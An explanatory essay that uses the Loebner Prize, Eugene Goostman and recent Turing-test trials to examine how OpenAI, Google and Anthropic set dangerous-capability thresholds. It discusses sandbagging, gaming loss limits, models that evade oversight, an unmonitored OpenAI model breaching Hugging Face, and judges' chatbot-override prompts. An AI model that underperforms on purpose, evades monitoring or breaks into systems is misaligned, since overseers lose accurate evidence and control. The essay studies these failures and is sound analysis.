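# What flawed public AI contests teach about setting dangerous capability thresholds

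## What a dangerous capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has promised to add safeguards or stop. The ability might be helping an untrained person make a biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computers without human direction. People in AI policy call such promises if-then commitments. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, noted in a call for research that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations. It used "evaluation" to mean the whole process of measuring a model's performance, including the test conditions and the questions.

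Deciding whether a model has reached the threshold works much like judging a public contest. AI has a long history of such contests, including conversation prizes, chatbot leaderboards and mathematics tests. In some, entrants did well without the ability the organisers were looking for. Companies' frameworks for threshold decisions date back only to 2023 and have produced few hard cases, so the contests are useful additional evidence of how such tests go wrong.

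### The five parts of a test

The organisers of a prize for translation software might promise the money to the first program that translates as well as a professional. That wording is the criterion, which fixes what counts as winning. Nobody can check every text in every language, so the organisers pick fifty newspaper articles as a proxy test, a measurable task that stands in for the ability the criterion describes. Three translators act as judge, and the pass mark is that they prefer the program's version at least half the time. The contest also has a party that gains from one result, the company that entered the program.

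A test for dangerous capability has the same parts. In one design from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an association of large AI developers, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's uplift, or how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than without it. The criterion concerns real weapons, the proxy is the simulation, and the pass mark is the amount of uplift that counts as too much.

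The last two parts resemble a well-run contest less closely. In the translation prize, the entrant and the judge are different people, but in most threshold decisions so far, the developer has built the model, chosen the tests and decided what the results mean. The developer also bears the burden if it decides that the model has crossed the threshold.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three fields the company tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up AI research. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that has one. A Critical capability opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI must already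 have adequate safeguards in place during development.

In biology, a model reaches High if it gives "novices" (people with a basic technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle of a threat without human involvement once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

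The decision runs in stages:

1. Staff run automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed the line. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best tools available. This effort to bring out a model's best performance is elicitation.
2. They put the results into a Capabilities Report.
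3. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, reads the report. It can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders.
4. The group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

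The pass marks in stage 1 aren't binding. The group reaches a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, so it can correct for a bad proxy but also discount an inconvenient one. The procedure is lopsided too, because low proxy scores can end it before any expert has tried to prove them wrong. If the automated scores stay under their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend nothing further.

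In 2025, OpenAI had no list of safeguards for Critical capabilities. Its rule was to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out this gap and the lack of detail about the capability tests. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that eleven days later the company announced it was rewriting a framework that no longer fitted the systems it was building.

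### Google's alert thresholds, and Anthropic's change of method

Google DeepMind's equivalent is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose main thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. The current version, 3.1, published in April 2026, adds lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and another for models that might evade human oversight. Cyberattack has only a critical level.

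Google carries out a critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. The assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which estimate how close the model is to a critical level. For each critical level, Google also sets a lower alert threshold that triggers closer assessment. This threshold is meant to provide a safety buffer, because models keep improving between full assessments and could otherwise reach a critical level unnoticed. A later version of the same model gets a new full assessment only if it shows a material gain and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

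When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google estimates how far it is from the critical level, brings in internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. If a model has reached a critical level, Google writes a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. "The appropriate governance function" inside Google decides whether to release the model externally.

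When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google may respond by updating the threshold, if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant. This can be sensible, because people stop paying attention to an alert that every model triggers. But a contest organiser who moved the finishing line after seeing who had crossed it would be expected to justify the decision, and Google's framework doesn't require any outsider to agree to the change.

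Google's levels also differ in where their wording puts the burden of proof. A model reaches the critical level for biological and similar weapons if it "provides" uplift that results in additional expected harm at severe scale. It reaches the tracked level for stealth if its abilities are such that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Ruling out an ability means showing with adequate confidence that the model lacks it. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is near a threshold, a model probably stays below a level that uses "provides" but reaches one that uses "cannot rule out".

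Both companies also choose their baselines carefully. OpenAI measures a model's help in biology against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures misuse against a world without generative AI. If the baseline were rival models currently on the market, each release would look harmless next to the previous one, and perhaps no model would ever reach the threshold. Both companies do consider rivals' models when deciding on safeguards. Google may treat a release as adding little risk when equally capable models with few protections are already public. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI admits this publicly, does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

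Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also used to have fixed levels, each with its own required safeguards. In February 2026 it moved to periodic risk reports, in which it argues for an overall judgement of how much danger its models pose.

### Compute and outcomes as alternatives

A threshold can also be based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on the model's abilities. This is called a compute threshold. The developer can estimate the number before training starts, an auditor can check it against records, and neither needs a test whose results could be disputed. But the number is only loosely related to what the model can do, and the relationship is weakening. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most Claude models of 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations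 to train.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute could miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most competitors', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation easier to trust than most companies' proposals for their own regulation.

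An outcome threshold is defined by effects in the world. OpenAI uses one to define "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be useless as a trigger for action, since the point is to act before anyone dies. Outcomes can work as triggers for slower processes, though, and both OpenAI and Google use them for AI research. Google's lower critical level for AI research applies once AI has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement can be met by either of two conditions, which it labels a leading and a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a capability, a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is an outcome, a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Such an outcome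 is hard to dispute, but a developer that waited for it would be several months into the acceleration before its own rule required it to halt.

Capability thresholds are more closely tied to harm than compute thresholds are, and they can trigger earlier than outcome thresholds, but they require someone to design a test.

### What the laws leave to the wording

State laws are starting to require these documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they define and assess their thresholds, and to comply with it. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

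The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 operations. The developer must then evaluate the model and mitigate the risk. Developers who sign the accompanying code of practice also commit to defining measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities.

Under the American laws in particular, the state enforces a promise that the company wrote. A precise criterion exposes the company to a finding of non-compliance, whereas one full of phrases like "as needed" and "holistic judgment" is very difficult to violate. An auditor in Illinois can check whether a developer followed its framework, but there may not be much to check if the framework lets the developer decide what counts as passing.

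### When the proxy and the criterion come apart

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. A recent dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how a respectable measurement can have low construct validity. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

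The table uses figures that Faisal (2026) relays in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* to compare four OpenAI models against two limits invented here for illustration. One limit stops any model whose loss falls below 0.88, and the other stops any model that scores above 145 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score | Loss limit (0.88) | Capability limit (145) |
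|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 | allows | allows |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 | allows | allows |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 | allows | stops |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | stops | allows |

The loss limit stops the weaker GPT-4.5 and lets the stronger o3 through. Kaplan interprets this to mean that loss puts a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound, and a safety limit needs an upper bound. However, the index measures general ability, not dangerous ability, and Radar Digital notes that the scores come from differing test set-ups. Pachocki had also proposed using loss together with other measurements, so the criticism applies fully only to a limit that uses loss alone. Still, a 22-point gap between models with almost identical loss is too large to attribute to the set-ups, and three successive Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale (130,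 133 and 140).

The two wrong entries in the loss column are examples of the two errors that any threshold test can make. Letting o3 through is a missed danger, because the model is above the threshold and the test doesn't flag it. Stopping GPT-4.5 is a false alarm. OpenAI wants its evaluations to have "high precision and high recall", the standard measures of these errors. Suppose a developer tests twenty models, four of which have the dangerous ability, and the test flags five models, including three of the four. Recall is the share of dangerous models that the test flags, here 3/4. Precision is the share of flagged models that are dangerous, here 3/5. Lowering the score at which the test flags a model generally improves recall and worsens precision.

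It's hard to see how anyone could verify that a threshold test scores well on both, because that requires knowing which models truly have the ability. In April 2025, OpenAI did not believe it had a single model at a Critical level to calibrate on. A developer can still choose which error to risk. A false alarm wastes time and money, but further testing can correct it, whereas the harm from a missed danger may be permanent. An alert threshold is a reasonable answer to this imbalance because the first response is only a closer look, and a developer can tolerate quite a few unnecessary ones. The danger of risking a miss instead became visible in 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during testing. By Pachocki's account, as Constantin reports it, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model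 could do.

So far this assumes that nobody is trying to influence the measurement. Goodhart's law covers the case where somebody is. It is usually paraphrased as saying that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Loss used to track ability reasonably well partly because no developer had a reason to separate the two, and a limit on loss would give developers that reason. According to the summary in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a developer could adjust its training at almost no cost so that the loss gets worse while the model stays as strong. This would be a superficial strategy, one that satisfies the rules of a test without serving its purpose. A developer could also stay honestly within the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit does not count and which Kaplan considers riskier.

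Ordinary cheating makes a program look better than it is. Kaplan's example does the opposite, which is the main reason to be careful when applying lessons from contests. Contest entrants want high scores, so organisers guard against tricks that inflate them. A developer facing a capability threshold may prefer a low score, because a high one can bring expensive safeguards, a delayed release or, at OpenAI's Critical level, a halt. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that the leading companies justify releasing their models partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk, and a low score supplies such a bound. A low score is also much easier to get than a high one. A model needs either the ability or a good trick to score high, but a careless prompt, a missing tool or a small computing budget is enough to make it score low,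 without anyone intending it (deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging). OpenAI therefore treats any one-time attempt at elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A company may still act against the incentive to score low. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI itself placed Astra at the Critical level for cyberattack.

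## The Loebner Prize and other public Turing tests

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, on any subject, and tries to work out which is which. The machine passes if judges do no better than chance. As The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* points out, Turing didn't specify how many judges there should be, what they should know, how long they should talk or how often the machine had to succeed. Anyone who wanted to hold the test in public had to decide these details.

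### The 1991 contest

Hugh Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment in New York, founded a yearly prize based on the Turing test. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised the first contest, held on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the prize committee. The fullest account is *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) by the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who was one of the referees and concluded that the prize shouldn't exist.

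The committee planned for ten judges, six programs and four human "confederates" for the programs to compete against. It recruited the judges and confederates through a newspaper job advertisement and chose people with "no special expertise in computer science". The committee knew that no program of the time had any chance at Turing's game, so it added two rules to help the programs. Each program and confederate had a single topic, which the judges had to keep to. The judges also had to avoid "trickery or guile" and talk as they naturally would with another person.

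On the day, three of the computers rented for the confederates wouldn't connect. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with only two confederates and cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet the press's deadlines. The programs' topics included burgundy wines, dry martinis and unhappy relationships, and one program posed as a seven-year-old talking about school. Of the two human confederates, Cynthia Clay talked about Shakespeare and Lisette Gozo about women's clothing.

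On average, the judges ranked both women as more human-like than all six programs. The best program, Joseph Weintraub's, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges mistook it for a person. Judges made eight such errors in total, including two about the relationships program and one about the seven-year-old. Three judges took Clay for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

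The ten judges were wrong in eight of their sixty verdicts on programs (13%) and three of their twenty verdicts on people (15%). They were about as likely to mistake a person for a program as the reverse, which suggests that many of them had little idea what to look for. Newspapers drew a different conclusion, with one headline reading "Computer fools half of human panel". Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue.

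### One mistake recorded as two

Each judge ranked the eight participants from least to most human-like, then drew a line across the list to separate the supposed computers from the supposed humans. The committee awarded the prize on the rankings alone and collected the lines for information, but the headline about half the panel was based on the lines.

Before the contest, the organisers told the judges that at least two participants were human and at least two were computers. Because exactly two were human, a judge who followed the instructions could not call a human a computer without also calling a computer human. The instructions would have done little harm if there had been four human confederates.

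Suppose a judge decides that Clay knows too much to be a person and ranks her fourth from the top, with Gozo first. The judge has to put at least two participants on the human side of the line, and Gozo is the only other human, so a program must join her even if the judge believes she is the only person taking part. The judge has made one mistake, about Clay, but the results show two, and one of them looks like a success for a program. With all four confederates present, the judge could have rejected Clay and still had three people to put on the human side. Mistaking a program for a person had no such side effect, because a judge could put both women and a program on the human side without misjudging either woman.

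Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight errors. Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instructions and drawn the line after a single entry, and that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had also ranked it above one or both of the women. He added that only two judges had mistaken a confederate for a computer (Shieber counts three), so the instructions could have forced at most two errors. Shieber answered that judges who disregard their instructions are not reassuring, that two forced errors was his point, and that the program's high rank came from a trick.

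Epstein is right that the instructions can't account for most of the errors, but his argument about the rankings is weaker than it looks. Because the line divides a single ranked list, a judge whom the instructions forced into an error always has a program ranked above the misjudged person. The instructions could therefore have forced some of the three judges he mentions into their errors. The other two of the five ranked both women above Weintraub's program and still put the program on the human side, so they thought at least three participants were human. The phrase "at least two" would not have corrected them, and a judge who assumed that the organisers had split the eight participants evenly would have looked for four humans.

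### Why "whimsical conversation" couldn't fail

Joseph Weizenbaum, a member of the prize committee, had used the same trick in ELIZA, a program he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. ELIZA picked out keywords, swapped the pronouns and returned the user's own statement as a question. Its best-known version played a psychotherapist from a school that reflects patients' remarks back to them, so its empty replies looked like professional technique. Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, recounts that even Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to be left alone with it.

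The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby then wrote PARRY, which simulated a patient with paranoia. He gave other psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and they did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Patients with paranoia often evade questions and change the subject, as a program does when it can't parse its input. Weizenbaum mocked the result by announcing that he had used only a typewriter to simulate a patient who never responds.

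Shieber named this superficial strategy "PARRY's finesse". The programmer picks a character whose normal behaviour includes the program's failures. Weintraub did the same by choosing whimsy as his topic. When one judge said they were ready for fun and asked for a joke to lift the clouds, his program gave a stock line about the weather and then asked why the judge needed to mention the fun. That reply would have been hopeless from a wine enthusiast, but whimsy is more a style of talking than a topic, and Weintraub's version was mostly nonsense. Replies that happened to fit made the program seem human, and the rest only made it seem whimsical, so no reply could count against it.

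A judge could still have exposed the program by testing it directly, but the rules didn't allow that. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that method the night before, and it broke the rule against trickery and guile. When Shieber told him so, Weintraub suggested repeating a question several times, which broke the same rule.

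The referees also had trouble with the rule. One suggestion was to allow anything a person might say to a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane. By that standard, a judge could ask whether Washington had any zoos but not whether it was bigger than a breadbasket. A question about marmosets in the Washington zoo seemed natural, but one referee thought it strayed from the topic of Washington. When a judge asked Clay why people called Mario Cuomo, the governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", the referees behind her were unsure whether that was still about Shakespeare.

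Dennett wrote in 1985 that restricting the judges' questions often leads people to drastically overestimate programs. He later chaired the Loebner Prize committee, which imposed such restrictions. In his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), he called the Loebner version of the test "truncated, dumbed down".

Shieber argued that the restrictions backfired because the committee had narrowed the domain but not the task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from an account is a task that a machine can do without understanding anything else about finance. But a natural conversation about burgundy takes nearly everything that a conversation about any other subject takes. So the topic rule brought programs no closer to real conversational ability, while the rule against trickery made it easier to do well without that ability. Shieber didn't blame Weintraub, who he thought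 had found an elegant loophole and "heartily deserved to win".

### Bigger springs

Loebner had required only that the committee hold a contest every year and award a prize each time. Shieber considered this a serious mistake and explained why by comparing the contest with a prize that had worked.

In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Nobody was working on such aircraft at the time, so the prize had a clear purpose. Engineers already understood aerodynamics, materials and the human body well enough that someone could win by combining existing knowledge. The prize committee consisted mainly of specialists, and it paid nothing until a team completed the course in front of a qualified judge. Paul MacCready's team did so in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. An earlier prize set a goal that was too far off.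 Around 1912, when one award-winning human-powered flight covered a metre at a height of ten centimetres, a Paris newspaper offered a prize for flying from Paris to Versailles and back, which nobody ever won.

Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time, and awarded every year to whoever got highest off the ground. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone enters the next contest with bigger springs. After twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress. Epstein had said almost the same thing in a speech after the 1991 contest, about the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber thought there had been plenty of progress, but it consisted of small results in linguistics and computer science that gave nobody an advantage in an annual contest.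 Such a contest could therefore make a simple program look nearly human and a growing science look stagnant.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that the guarantee of an award each year was the whole inducement, because entrants needed to know that they were competing with each other and "not against someone's idea of the perfect program". He added that an annual prize left time for long-term work, since there would always be another chance to win. He also argued that a concerted effort to fly with springs might have led to better springs, which would have made Mozart's 1781 mail coach journey to Vienna less painful.

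That last point is fair, because research often does pay off in unplanned ways. But the early contests went much as one would expect from Shieber's story. In a postscript about the 1992 contest, Shieber reported that the number of programs had fallen from six to three and that Weintraub had won again with the same approach, this time under the topic "men vs. women". By 1995 Weintraub had won four of the five contests. The programs that eventually imitated people well were large language models, which nobody had built to win the Loebner Prize.

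Shieber later turned his criticism into five principles for AI prizes, published in *AI Magazine* in 2016. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, lists them:

- **Occasional awards:** the organisers give the prize only when somebody has earned it.
- **Flexible rules:** the judges follow the spirit of the rules and not just the letter.
- **Transparent results:** the public can inspect what happened.
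- **Absolute criteria:** being the best entrant isn't enough to win.
- **A reasonable goal:** the task lies beyond current technology, but not impossibly far beyond it.

Shieber added that a numerical pass mark needs "headroom", so that reaching it shows human-level performance and not just a good score on an easy version of the task. The Loebner Prize, by design, broke the rules on occasional awards and absolute criteria. Of the five rules, flexibility is the most open to both good use and abuse. A committee free to follow the spirit of the rules could have refused Weintraub the prize, but it could also have refused someone whose success it found inconvenient. Publishing the transcripts partly addresses this problem, because outsiders can then check whether the committee interpreted its rules reasonably.

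In 2016 Shieber doubted that any prize for general AI could soon satisfy all five principles, because the full Turing test was still too hard for programs, though it no longer is.

### From 1995 to the last contest

The committee eventually dropped the restrictions. Hutchens describes the 1995 contest as the first formal Turing test, because judges could talk about anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish. The judges all worked in the computer industry, mostly as journalists. The programs did considerably worse than in earlier years.

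Thomas Whalen's results show how much depended on the rules. His program won in 1994, when each conversation still had a set topic. For 1995 he invented a character who could plausibly know very little, a barely literate cleaner who didn't read newspapers and had never seen prime-time television because he worked nights. The cleaner was in trouble at work over a stolen radio. The program did well when judges asked about the radio and badly when they changed the subject. When asked whose office he cleaned, the cleaner answered, "What?" Weintraub's program, which didn't need judges to follow a story, won again.

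Chatbots can't have become much worse in a year, so most of the drop in 1995 must reflect weaknesses that went undetected under the old rules. The committee lifted the ban on trick questions and brought in knowledgeable judges at the same time, so it's hard to say which change mattered more. The prize was still awarded that year, so the list of winners doesn't show the drop.

According to Hutchens, a program would win the $100,000 grand prize for passing the test if its median rank beat that of at least one human, so it only had to outrank the least convincing person. In 1991 three judges took Clay for a computer because she was well informed, or for some similar reason. With a few more judges like them, a program could have won the grand prize without improving at all.

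Hutchens entered two programs in 1996 and called them "glorious hacks". University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize* records that he programmed that year's winner. Others tried to fix the contest by making it harder. *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) discusses a proposal to require programs to handle sound and images as well as text, on the theory that a program can't understand words it has never connected to anything in the world. Nobody had fully defined the requirement, and it started its own controversy.

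Most of the field paid little attention by then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*, simple lines of questioning exposed all the entrants of the 1990s, and prominent researchers regularly called the contest an embarrassment. Some wanted to replace it with a test that relied less on deception, such as the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, notes that the contest last ran in 2019, in a very different format.

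### How a forecast became a pass mark

In his 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a recent paper on imitation games, points out that this was a forecast of machines' progress. The 70% figure resembles a pass mark but wasn't part of the test. A judge who is right 70% of the time is still doing much better than chance, so a machine could fulfil the forecast without passing the test.

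In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London. A program called "Eugene Goostman", which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced 10 of the 30 judges that it was human. In *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the university declared Eugene the first program to pass the Turing test. The university counted a computer as passing if judges mistook it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. The 30% comes from subtracting Turing's 70% from 100%.

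Shieber objected within days, in *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), that judges had identified the program correctly almost 70% of the time. He added that ELIZA had arguably fulfilled Turing's forecast about 35 years early, which suggests how undemanding the forecast was. But the forecast is easy to confuse with passing the test. Shieber's own 1994 report had described the same sentence of Turing's as a prediction that computers would pass the test "at a reasonably sophisticated level".

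The London contest avoided some of the mistakes of 1991. Judges could ask about anything, and a professor from another university adjudicated. The time limit was still a serious problem, because judges had only five minutes to talk to a human and a program simultaneously. One judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, told Shieber that the system was often slow to respond and that a judge might average only four or five exchanges with each.

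Like PARRY, Eugene had a persona that excused its mistakes. Its creator, Vladimir Veselov, explained that a boy of 13 can claim to know anything, while his age makes it "perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". His supposed nationality excused his poor English. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has, it answered, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" It gave the same answer for an ant. The judges may have had similar exchanges, but outsiders couldn't check at first, because the organisers had released neither the transcripts nor the current version of the program when Slate (2014) covered the announcement.

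Even taken at face value, the pass was extremely narrow. The program had to fool more than 30% of the thirty judges, so it would have failed if it had fooled nine instead of ten. With so few judges, a 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 19% to 51%. Five programs also took part, and any of them could have passed. If each had a true success rate of only 25%, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one would fool ten or more judges would be about two in three.

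*The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll* goes further than Shieber and rejects percentages altogether. It argues that passing means having a real, lifelong capacity for conversation, like a pen-pal's, which no count of judges fooled in five minutes can establish. The post relies on Turing's remark that a statistical survey would be an absurd way to settle whether machines can think. That's a stretch, because Turing was rejecting polls as a way to find out what the word "think" means, not as a way to score a game. But the post is right that the test was meant to detect a lasting ability, and a percentage from a short session is only a proxy for that.

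### GPT-4.5 and the persona prompt

Large language models have made the choice of pass mark a more practical question. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran a much more careful version of the test. Their judges, who were psychology students and paid online participants, chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes and then said which was the person. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, analysed 1,023 games and published the transcripts.

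The researchers also varied the instructions that the models received. One prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and gave some background on the game and recent news. The other added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games with the persona and 36% without it. Random guessing would produce 50%.

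The table shows whether these results and Eugene's would pass under Reading's 30% mark and Turing's 50% mark. The comparison is rough because the 2014 contest used different judges and a different procedure.

| Program | Judged human | More than 30% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 23% | fails | fails |
| Eugene Goostman (2014) | 33% | passes | fails |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | passes | fails |
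| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | passes | passes |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | passes | passes |

The 30% mark is barely above the score of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Among the online participants, ELIZA won 20 of 73 games (27%), and two more wins would have put it above 30%.

A 50% mark has its own problems. Jones and Bergen wanted to show that judges couldn't tell a program from a person, so they checked whether its win rate was significantly below 50%. A program can pass such a test simply because it played too few games. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of 76 games against online participants, or 42%, which was not significantly below half. If it had won at the same rate over four times as many games, it would clearly have failed. To guard against this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to confirm that their judges could detect a weak program, and they also tested whether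 each program did significantly *better* than 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so against both online participants and students, so its pass doesn't depend on a small sample. LLaMa's pass is less secure, because it won 65% of its games against online participants but only 45% against students.

The persona partly repeats PARRY's trick, because an introverted young person who writes in slang can get away with short answers and gaps in knowledge. But the judges in this trial could ask whatever they liked, and the model still had to give a sensible answer to each question, which Weintraub's program never had to do. Jones and Bergen repeated the trial with longer, fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed at that length too.

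The persona seems to have brought out an ability to imitate people that the plain prompt left unused. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Someone who had tried only the plain prompt could have concluded, with statistical support, that one of the most advanced models of early 2025 was no better at passing for human than a program sixty years older.

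The choice of prompt also makes it unclear whose performance the test measures. Jones and Bergen picked their persona after trying five prompts on seven models. Bergen suggested that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that requires. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish trial in which a model received the same description of the experiment as the human participants and wrote its own role prompt. The model passed, which is evidence against Bergen's suggestion, but the trial had only 36 games, and the researchers helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answer each time.

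The judges' methods resembled those the referees saw in 1991. Although they were free to ask anything, the judges made small talk in 61% of games. The most accurate judges were the few who typed nonsense or tried standard ways of overriding a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. The Loebner committee had banned such questions. Jones and Bergen caution that the questions themselves may not have made the difference, since skilful judges may be more likely to ask them.

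Judges most often based their verdicts on writing style, and some took an error as a sign of humanity. Similarly, Clay's extensive knowledge of Shakespeare had made her look like a machine in 1991. Passing now depends partly on a model not displaying all its knowledge. Bergen concludes that the test "increasingly" measures humanlikeness, whereas Turing meant it to measure intelligence. The criterion's wording hasn't changed since 1950, but its construct validity has, because programs can now seem less human by being too capable.

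### Forecasts tied to the Loebner Prize

The Loebner Prize contest ended before any program could plausibly have won its prize for passing the Turing test, which caused trouble for people who had used the prize as a yardstick. In September 2021, two years after the last contest, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question about when the contest would award its silver medal to an AI that passed the test. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) attracted five forecasters, whose median answer was July 2031. Metaculus closed the question in March 2025 and resolved it as "Ambiguous".

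A more prominent Metaculus question asks when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI system". One of its four criteria is passing a Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner silver medal. Because an equivalent test is enough, the criterion still applies now that the contest has ended, but someone has to decide which other tests qualify. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* predicted that this criterion would be the hardest of the four, because it was the only one with a human opponent trying to make the system fail.

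In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He counted three of the four criteria as met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd Schema Challenge by GPT-3, and a score of 75% on the SAT, an American college admissions test, by GPT-4. Only a classic Atari game remained. The tally is generous because it credits three different models, while the question asks about one system. It also assumes that Jones and Bergen's trial is equivalent to the Loebner test. That's reasonable, given how much weaker the old contest's judging often was, but the organisers who could have confirmed it no longer run the contest.

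If a capability threshold referred to an outside benchmark and that benchmark closed, the developer would have the same room to interpret the threshold. A developer that let its testers make only natural, on-topic requests would be repeating the Loebner Prize's 1991 rules, though its testers would be more likely to miss a dangerous ability than to credit the system with an impressive one it lacked.

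## The Winograd Schema Challenge and shared tasks in language understanding

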